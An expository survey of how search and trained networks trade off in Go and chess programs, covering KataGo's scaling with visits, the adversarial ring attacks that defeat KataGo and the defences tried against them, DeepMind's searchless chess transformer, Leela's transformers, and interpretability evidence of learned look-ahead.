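With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone should win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. This estimate uses a power of ten where the formula printed in the paper has an exponential, which would give about one game in 200. The exponential is probably a mistake, because the paper also equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, which fits the power of ten. The full program's match against AlphaGo Master, a version rated 327 points lower, also fits the power of ten. The full program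 won 89 of 100 games, where the power of ten predicts 87 and the exponential 69. The figure of one in 210,000 is inferred from results against other programs of intermediate strength, on the assumption that differences in strength add up from one program to the next.

The network was strong even without search. It was rated 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors, so its expected score against that program was about 37%. But the network had learned from search, since every position it trained on came with the results of one. The comparison therefore shows the effect of removing search from play, not what a network could learn if search were also removed from training.

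At the rate AlphaGo Zero searched in training, it could run about 20,000 simulations in five seconds. A better network leads to stronger play in the same thinking time. When Silver and colleagues kept the training games and the thinking time fixed, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points.

Later measurements come from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which trains in much the same way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) plotted the ratings of several KataGo networks against visits per move, the usual measure of search. One visit means the network plays without search. Each network's rating rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the visits, and the lines had similar shapes, with better networks higher. For the strongest network at the time, 8 visits per move added about 325 points to its rating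 without search, and 512 visits added 1,762. They estimated that this network played like a weak professional without search and passed the best humans somewhere beyond 128 visits.

The network also played 3,200 games without search against a much older KataGo network that searched with 1,600 visits per move, and won 27. KataGo had overtaken the earlier open-source programs after 513 GPU-days of training, while the newer network had received at least 15,881. About thirty times as much training therefore did not make up for the lack of search.

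*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that on a 9-by-9 board, extra simulations also strengthen networks trained with KLENT, so the benefit of search at play time is not limited to AlphaZero-style training. That benefit is limited on small boards, however. According to the notes to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, with more visits both sides get close to optimal play and draw more often, which makes rating gaps depend heavily on how much each side searches.

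Better networks have continued to improve play on the full board. KataGo now has transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports much stronger analysis with the same number of simulations. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the organisers of KataGo's 2026 match against Shin, the strongest professional, gave him two extra stones and more time to make the chances roughly equal.

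### How much training replaces a search

If training and search both raise strength, it should be possible to measure how much of one replaces the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns claiming cells and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play one another, with 1,024 games per pair. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of this size, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each network fell.

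Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with $k$ times as much training computation as its opponent has odds of about $k^{1.25}$ to 1 of winning, so a player with twice as much wins roughly two games in three. Jones points out that the result is almost the same in a very simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins.

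Those ratings all used a search of 64 nodes, the size used in training. Jones then took a selection of the 9-by-9 networks and varied the search at play time from 1 node to 512. As *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes in a reanalysis of one of these networks, the search in training stayed at 64 nodes, so every difference along its curve comes from search during play. At equal strength, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much computation during play:

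$$C_{\text{play}}\propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18} .$$

If this held over the whole range, a network would need about 200 times as much training to play as well with a single node as it previously did with 512.

The rate favors training, but total computation also depends on the number of games, because a developer trains the network once and runs search in every game. Multiplying the training computation by ten adds nine times the original amount and cuts the computation for each game by fourteen fifteenths. This reduces the total only if all the games would otherwise take more than about 9.6 times the original training computation. For a program that plays only a few important games, search takes less computation than the extra training.

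Jones had expected computation during play to improve results much more than the same amount of computation in training, and was surprised at how easily one could replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Search is therefore well targeted, but the program discards most of its results after the game.

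The measurement covers one simple game on small boards. A network with half a million weights can reach perfect play on the 9-by-9 board after under three hours of training on one graphics card, so adding more training or search soon stops improving play. More training also can't replace any more search once the search is down to one node.

According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. They warn in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) that the relation may not carry over to Go, chess or shogi, which have far more possible moves. If it does, a network up to a hundred times larger would have made AlphaGo Zero stronger for the same training time. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so AlphaGo Zero would have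 searched less under a time limit.

### Attacks that survive search

Elo ratings summarise how a program does against the opponents it usually plays. Wang and colleagues looked for an opponent that KataGo would handle badly by training new networks solely to beat one fixed version of it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, and its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

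Their first attacker exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It brought about positions in which KataGo passed because its network rated it far ahead, although it was behind under the scoring rules in force. The attacker then passed too and won. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games, and just before losing, its network typically put its chance of winning above 99.5%. With a search of just 8 visits per move, it lost only 15%. A version of the attacker that also modelled KataGo's search, which took more compute, won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Search could find the mistake easily because the game ended two moves later, and the final position could be scored by the rules instead of estimated by the network.

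The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring around some of the attacker's own stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Search helped much less against this attack. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. With the ban on early passing lifted, it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human in normal play. In smaller tests of 50 games each, the attacker won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

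The drop from 97% to 72% corresponds to roughly 40 Elo points per doubling of search. Wang and colleagues' estimate for normal play comes to about 150 points per doubling for an older KataGo network. The small samples make the 40-point figure imprecise, but search clearly helped much less than usual.

The way the search uses the network may explain why. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in nearly every position where it is still on the board, a search that stops before the capture averages many evaluations that share the same error, and more simulations do not cancel it. The bound that Ross and colleagues used for combining search with stored values limits the remaining error to $\gamma^D\epsilon$ after $D$ steps, but Go has no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound stays at $\epsilon$ until the search reaches the end of the game. The network's priors can also steer simulations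 away from the moves that would save the ring. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single scale of strength can therefore rank all these players. The trick also works without a computer's precision. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The attacker's training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

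The probable cause is that the training loss covers only positions from self-play, in which KataGo rarely builds such rings. Meta-trained networks with memory have the same limitation, because the argument that they behave Bayes-optimally covers only sequences that are likely in training.

### Retraining the network

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack. By May 2023, the newest network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The older network had lost most of its games even with ten million visits per move. The new network was also larger, but the attacker's win rate fell steadily after the change in training, so the added positions probably explain most of the improvement.

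However, the repair failed when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network. The attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and retraining the defender, for nine rounds. The second used a transformer instead of a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, in case the convolutional design caused the misjudgement of large rings.

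The table shows how often new ring attacks succeeded, by the number of visits the defender made per move. The researchers trained each attacker against the network it faced. The 27% figure comes from the summary article *Beyond the Board*.

| Defending network | Attacker's wins | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
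| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | – | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

Adding attack positions to self-play and training against a series of attackers both protected the network well against attacks it had already been trained against. After nine rounds, the defender with some search lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers. Ordinary amounts of search were enough to hold off the separately trained attacker, and longer training did not raise that attacker's win rate above 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits. But the last attacker in the series, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computation, still won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 visits. To a human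 player, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are just as easy to defend against.

A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggests that some of the newer attacks place the collapse so many moves ahead that the network doesn't detect it. That could explain why a search of a few thousand visits defeated one attack. It is a weaker explanation for the attacks that still succeed at 65,536 visits, which probably work because the network makes the same error in most of the positions in the search tree.

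The transformer result rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 visits to play at the level of top humans, so the result does not show how KataGo's own recent transformers would fare. The researchers think the remaining possible cause is self-play itself, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may settle into a flawed way of judging groups that neither side ever exploits. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the network to resist them.

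## Chess: a transformer trained to imitate a search engine

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network on a very large scale using the searches of a different program, the chess engine Stockfish. One of them, Grégoire Delétang, had worked on the bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues. A reviewer of that earlier work had cited chess as a game where choosing a move takes look-ahead even though nothing is hidden. A network that plays strong chess without searching would seem to answer that objection, though how fully depends on how the network learned.

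### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish assumes that both players will choose what is best for them. It looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, with White taking the highest value available and Black the lowest. Suppose that White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program scores the results from White's side in this order:

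$$\max\{\min(3,5,7),\ \min(1,?,?),\ \min(6,4,8)\}=4 .$$

If White plays the first move, Black's best reply leaves White with 3. The first reply to the second move is worth only 1, so Black could hold White to 1 or less there. White already has a move worth 3, so the program can drop that branch without scoring the two positions marked with question marks. The third move is worth 4, so White plays it, and the program has scored seven positions instead of nine.

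This method is called alpha-beta search. Alpha and beta are the results that the two sides can already guarantee themselves, and the program abandons a branch once it is clear that one side would avoid it. Skipping these branches never changes the answer, but the number of positions skipped depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with the third move, it could have rejected each of the others after a single reply and needed only five scores. With 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 729 million ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. With perfect ordering, the program has to score only about 54,000 of the resulting positions.

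Stockfish scores the positions at the ends of its branches with a small neural network called NNUE. A move changes only a few squares, so the network can reuse most of its previous calculation. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes how early versions used hand-written scoring rules and how Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search when it switched to a network. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero instead use a large, slow network and an MCTS that examines far fewer positions.

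### Fifteen billion labels

For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, mostly between human players of widely varying strength. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken almost 24 years to compute one after another. The researchers later released the data as a benchmark called ChessBench.

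The transformers were trained on three prediction tasks. A state-value network receives a position and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program tries each legal move on an internal board, runs the network on the new position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. An action-value network receives a position and a candidate move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. A behavioural-cloning network learns to predict Stockfish's first choice. It gives every move a probability, and the program plays the most probable one.

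The main model used action values. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network gives a probability to each bin. If $z_k$ is the chance of winning that bin $k$ stands for, the program plays

$$\arg\max_a\ \sum_k z_k\,P_\theta(z_k\mid s,a),$$

the legal move with the highest average prediction. In a position with 30 legal moves, this takes 30 forward passes.

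In a comparison of small networks, the one trained on action values solved 83% of test puzzles, the one trained on state values solved 78%, and the one trained to clone Stockfish's moves solved 66%. The action-value network had more training labels, because each position supplies an action value for every legal move but only one state value and one best move. When every network received 40 million labels, the two value networks played equally well, and cloning was still about 250 Elo points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that Stockfish's first choice provides too little information, since it does not show whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost a rook. Cloning also uses only one forward pass per decision, which may account for some of the gap.

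The number of layers also affected how many puzzles the network solved. Among networks with the same number of weights, one with 16 layers solved 81% of the puzzles and one with 2 layers solved 55%. Going to 32 layers brought no further gain. More layers allow more calculation steps in sequence, so the result fits the idea that the network computes something step by step. However, a network with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2.

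### Results against people and programs

The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 games of blitz (fast games of a few minutes per player) against humans. That is a grandmaster's rating on the site. In a separate run of 228 games, almost all against other programs, it reached only 2299.

Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network chances to spoil a win. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also be better at punishing tactical mistakes.

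The teacher's rating is strong evidence for the second explanation. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move is far too strong for any human, yet it was rated only 2713 against programs, so a player rated 2299 on that scale could still beat very strong humans. The third explanation also has support. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most of the losses to programs were each due to a single tactical blunder.

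The table gives ratings from the researchers' own tournament and scores on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, both from the first version of the paper. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | 2007 | 85.5% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | 2224 | 92.1% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2299 | 93.5% |
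| AlphaZero, policy only | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value of each legal move | 1853 | 82.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2706 | 99.1% |

Search added 882 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 649 to its value network. The largest transformer was much stronger than either network without search, but it had about ten times as many weights as AlphaZero's network. The transformer's expected score was about 24% against AlphaZero with search and 9% against the engine it was trained to imitate.

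The puzzles range in difficulty from 399 to 2867 on Lichess's scale. Stockfish did best at every level, followed by Leela, AlphaZero with search, and then the transformer, which came close to AlphaZero. Memorization of the training data cannot explain the transformer's results, because only 1.3% of the puzzles started from a position in the training set. The training set also has about 57 labels for each of the network's weights, too many for the network to store one by one.

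Generalisation had limits, however. When the smallest network played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Missing history and missing look-ahead

The transformer's input contains where the pieces are, whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. It omits one part of the belief state, the record of earlier positions, which matters because a player can claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time. The inputs for the first and third occurrence of a position can therefore be almost identical, although one may be winning and the other drawn. More training cannot fix this, because the information is missing from the input.

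For games on Lichess, the researchers added a check that scores a move at 50% if it would complete a repetition. The check catches only the move that completes the repetition. If the opponent can force a repetition several moves later, avoiding it requires both a record of the game and look-ahead.

The network was also slow to finish the game in won positions. In one example it could force checkmate in three moves, but played a different knight check that led to mate in five. Either move wins, but on the next turn the network might switch to another plan, and a longer game gives it more chances to make a mistake. Some of these games ended in draws or even losses.

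Ruoss and colleagues describe this as another problem that only access to the game's history can solve, but that seems doubtful. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves, and the researchers replaced every such report with 100%. If the labels had kept the number, a player with no memory could always choose the shortest mate and be sure of making progress. Remembering the previous plan or doing a short search would also help, but the immediate cause is that the labels omit the number of moves to mate.

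The remedy was to add Stockfish. If the network scored its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. A search engine therefore chose some of the moves in the Lichess games, but only in positions that the network already rated as won.

Tactical blunders show the lack of look-ahead more clearly. In one loss, the network's bishop captured a pawn on the edge of the board. White then advanced a neighbouring pawn, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to attack it. The queen took the bishop on the next move. No information was hidden, and a search three moves deep would have found this sequence.

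### Was it the strongest network without search?

The first version of the paper compared the transformer with AlphaZero but not with Leela. It called the transformer the strongest chess engine without explicit search, to the best of its authors' knowledge. A critique titled *Contra Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* objected that Leela's networks were already stronger.

Leela's developers, writing as Lc0 (2024), soon published a test on Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. Their newest network, using one forward pass per move, solved more of the puzzles than DeepMind's network, which scored every legal move. The developers had an interest in the outcome, and they took DeepMind's scores from a graph in DeepMind's paper instead of running both networks on the same puzzles.

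A more basic problem with using puzzles to settle the question is that they always contain something to find, unlike most positions in a real game. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a Leela network further on puzzle solutions alone. Its score on unseen puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points.

Games between the networks are better evidence, and they support the critique. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports 1,000 games between each of its Leela-style networks and DeepMind's. The largest Leela-style network was rated 2347 using its policy and 2385 using its values, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that Leela's networks have higher ratings without search.

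The critique is therefore correct about the record, but this does not undermine the main result. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether an ordinary transformer with ordinary supervised training could approximate Stockfish, whereas Leela's developers had spent years adapting their networks to chess.

The word "grandmaster" also drew objections. A note later added to *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* reports that the researchers replied with unpublished results supporting the claimed strength. Miłosz and colleagues still avoid the word. They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from in-person tournaments, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where humans have time to calculate. Apart from blitz on Lichess, they found only one record of such a network playing a person, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing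 Transformer* (2026). In that match, a Leela network won all five games against an opponent rated just above 2100, below the 2500 required for the grandmaster title.

### Leela's transformers

Leela originally used convolutional networks, as AlphaZero did. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), these had trouble relating distant squares. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move, so this is a bigger handicap in chess than in Go. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adjusts the links between squares to suit the position. Its input includes the seven previous positions, which gives it some of the history that DeepMind's network lacked.

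They trained it on games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, it learned to predict the search's visit counts and the winner. They then ran a tournament without tree search. The last column gives their estimate of the computation per decision, in billions of arithmetic operations, assuming 20 legal moves.

| Network and method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Computation |
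|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela transformer, value of each move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| DeepMind transformer, value of each move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela convolutional network, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela convolutional network, value of each move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

The policy of Leela's transformer beat DeepMind's network with less than a fiftieth of the computation. Leela's transformer could evaluate 56 positions, enough for a small tree search, with the computation DeepMind's network uses on one move, so doing without search does not necessarily save computation.

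Replacing a convolutional network with the transformer also added more than 100 Elo points to the full program, which uses search. Versions of Leela with such transformers won three Top Chess Engine Championship events in which Stockfish also played. Stockfish still leads on general rating lists. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on one list in April 2026. These ratings come from a different pool of players, so they cannot be compared with those in the table. AlphaZero's gain of 649 to 882 points from search, with the network unchanged, is still the best measure here of what search adds.

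More search does not always give a better judgement, though. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, playing Stockfish, reached a fortress, a position where the weaker side cannot be broken down. One forward pass of their network gave a 76% chance of a draw, and the game was drawn. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its advantage as equivalent to seven pawns, and its evaluation continued to predict a win for more than 100 moves. The fortress holds however deep the search goes, so every branch ends in a position that Stockfish's evaluation misjudges. KataGo's search failed against the ring attack for much the same reason. Monroe and Chalmers chose this position to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

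### Training a network to play without search

Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why learning to imitate a search is not quite the same as learning to play without one. First, the way a search divides its visits among moves is only a rough guide to which move is best for a player who will not search later. A line that wins only with exact play may be a good choice for the search but a bad one for the network. Second, the training games come from a stronger player, so the network, playing alone, reaches positions that those games seldom contain.

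To correct this, they let the released Leela transformer play against itself without search and adjusted it according to the results. They also added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy had risen by about one percentage point. The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Since it was the best of many versions, the true gain is probably smaller. It is the strongest policy of this kind in these studies, by a small margin.

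The tests on forced checkmates show where a single forward pass is no longer enough. The middle column gives the original network's score when it has to find every move. The last column is a rough estimate of how often it finds the first move, assuming the remaining moves are as hard to find as an average mate one move shorter.

| Length of forced mate | Solved | First move found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
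| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer mates are harder partly because they require more correct moves, but the estimate suggests that the first move also becomes harder to find as the mate gets further away. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice, so even a small search that compared its top few moves could correct many of these errors. The extra training mostly corrected near misses like these, and it recovered none of the 390 solutions to which the original network had given a probability below 5%.

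Tactical errors remain the typical weakness of chess transformers that do not search, as *CHSM8* (2026) noted in October 2026.

### DiffuSearch: predicting future positions

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to build look-ahead into the network. Their model, DiffuSearch, predicts its next move together with the three moves after that and the positions in between. It starts with these blank, fills them in, then erases the guesses it gave the lowest probability and fills those in again, for up to 20 rounds. Its predictions of later moves can therefore change its choice of first move. Stockfish supplied the best line of play from each training position.

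Trained on 100,000 games, DiffuSearch reached 1995 Elo in Ye and colleagues' own tournament. A transformer that predicted only the next move reached 1467, one that predicted action values reached 1521, and one that used MCTS with 100 simulations reached 1469. They conclude that DiffuSearch's implicit search can do better than explicit search.

This comparison understates what explicit search can do. MCTS added 2 points to the plain policy's rating here, whereas search added hundreds to AlphaZero's. The search relied on a value network that reached a rating of only 1078 when it chose moves by itself, and bad evaluations give a search little useful guidance. All the models were small and were trained on at most a hundredth as many games as Ruoss and colleagues used.

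Another experiment casts some doubt on whether DiffuSearch is really searching. With 10,000 training games, a network that predicted only the next move agreed with Stockfish 22.1% of the time, while DiffuSearch agreed 41.3% of the time. DiffuSearch still scored 39.5% when the future moves in its training data were random but the positions followed correctly from them. About 90% of the gain therefore came without any information about good replies, which a real search depends on. Learning how moves change the board seems to have helped far more than learning what a strong opponent would do.

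The predicted futures were also unreliable. With the smaller training set, the first predicted move was almost always legal, but the fourth was legal only about half the time. Training on more games made the predicted positions much more accurate. DiffuSearch may learn something closer to search at a larger scale, but these results are also consistent with position prediction mainly teaching it the rules.

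### Search during play and search in the labels

"Without search" describes how a program chooses a move during play, and it covers methods that look ahead by different amounts. Leela's policy is the clearest case, since it makes one forward pass and examines no later position. Ye and colleagues classify the value methods as search to a depth of one. This description fits state values well, because the program tries every legal move on an internal board and scores each resulting position. It fits action values less well, because the program never sets up the next position and the network has to work out a move's consequences within its forward pass. Neither method explicitly examines the opponent's replies.

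Each of the 15.3 billion labels summarises a search that followed the replies, which the program itself does not do. When the network rates a sacrifice highly, it may be reproducing the kind of evaluation that Stockfish reached in similar positions by calculating the line. Leela's networks also learned from search, through the visit counts. In the terms used for AlphaGo Zero, both are distilled, amortised versions of a search. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained this way is unlikely to become much stronger than its teacher. AlphaGo Zero's repeated improvement avoids this limit.

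This limits how much the chess results support the argument about the bandit agents. Mikulik and colleagues needed two conditions: that some setting of the weights produce the optimal policy, and that training find it. The chess networks are good evidence for a weaker form of the first, since they show that a network of moderate size can represent a very strong policy for a game far too large to tabulate. They are much less evidence for the second, because they were trained on answers computed by a search program, while the bandit agents learned from reward alone. Miłosz and colleagues did train on the results of games without any search, but they started with a network that had already learned from a search program, and gained fewer than 20 points.

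## Look-ahead found inside trained networks: Leela and Sokoban

Leela's policy network chooses a move in a single forward pass, with no explicit search through later positions. But its layers run one after another, and training could have taught them to work out a line of play internally. We cannot tell from the moves alone whether this happens, because a large enough stock of learned patterns might produce the same moves. Researchers have therefore looked for information about future moves inside Leela's network and inside a recurrent network that solves the puzzle game Sokoban. They have also altered that information to see whether the network's behavior changes.

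### Three tests on Leela's policy network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Each layer computes 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the board's 64 squares. The final score of a move depends only on the activations of the piece's starting and landing squares. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the activations of those moves' starting and landing squares.

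They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They removed every puzzle that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also removed the puzzles that the main network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the best line. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black must take it with a pawn, and a White rook then gives checkmate on the file the pawn left. If the network looks ahead here, the square where the rook will land should already affect its choice of the knight move.

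Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the network into another. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered puzzle. If Leela then gives the right move a much lower probability, its choice depended on information stored at that square. They measured the effect in log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives the right move.

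The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move mattered most in the last layers. In between, the landing square of the third move stood out. Replacing its activations in layer 10 (the layers are numbered 0 to 14) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower it from 50% to 37%.

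The second test examined the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between squares. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much one square takes in from another. In head L12H12, the weight that passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's was often large. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

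Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from passing on information from the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect. This would be expected if the network uses its rook heads to work out what a rook would attack from a square it has not yet reached.

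The third test used a probe, a small model trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. On a copy of Leela with random weights, its accuracy was only 15%, so the probe was not computing the move by itself.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, and patching shows that a network uses some information without identifying it. Together they are good evidence that in these positions the network represents the player's move after next, and that its choice of move depends on that representation. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary play, because the researchers deliberately chose hard tactical positions that the network got right. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square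 as the first move, compared with 47% before selection, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) divided the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. In three-move puzzles where every move landed on a different square, patching any single head had little effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that do not. The network therefore seems to use different mechanisms for different kinds of position instead of one general procedure.

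Cruz also tested later moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of the first in most groups of puzzles. Probes could partly predict the seventh move, but their accuracy fell with distance, and Cruz thinks the seventh is near the network's limit. The count includes the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's third after the one being chosen.

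To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz found 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave probabilities of about one half each. Patching the landing square of the *third* move in one line often made the *first* move of the other line more likely. This shows that later moves from both lines affect the choice, but not that the network works out the value of each line and compares them. A player comparing the lines would also favor one on finding that the follow-up to the other no longer worked, but when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely.

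Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned "knight sacrifice, then rook mate" as a single pattern might also store information on both landing squares. However, L12H12 appears to respond to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five. This is evidence against a mere list of memorized patterns, because it means the network can use the same component at different distances.

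### Puzzles solved in a middle layer and lost in the output

Even a real calculation inside a network need not determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same Leela network and found thousands of positions in which the right move appears in a middle layer but the network ends up choosing a different one.

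They used a method called the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. They took the activations after a given layer, removed the contributions of later layers, and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gave them a policy for each layer. They then had these policies play a tournament against one another, always choosing the most probable move.

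| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers account for 60% of the total gain. Training never required the earlier layers to produce a move by themselves, so part of their weakness may come from a poor fit with the scoring stage.

Strength rose with depth, but the full network got many puzzles wrong that some middle layer had solved. Sandmann and colleagues applied the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues to these "forgotten" puzzles and found 8,648 that qualified, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved, or about 37 forgotten puzzles for every 100 solved. They counted a puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore follow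 the winning line if someone else played the first move.

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and it ends in checkmate in almost half. The right first move is usually a check or a capture, yet in 68% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. In 97%, the network's own value estimate is higher after the right move than after the move its policy chose. That may help explain why Leela networks solve more puzzles when a program picks moves using the networks' value estimates.

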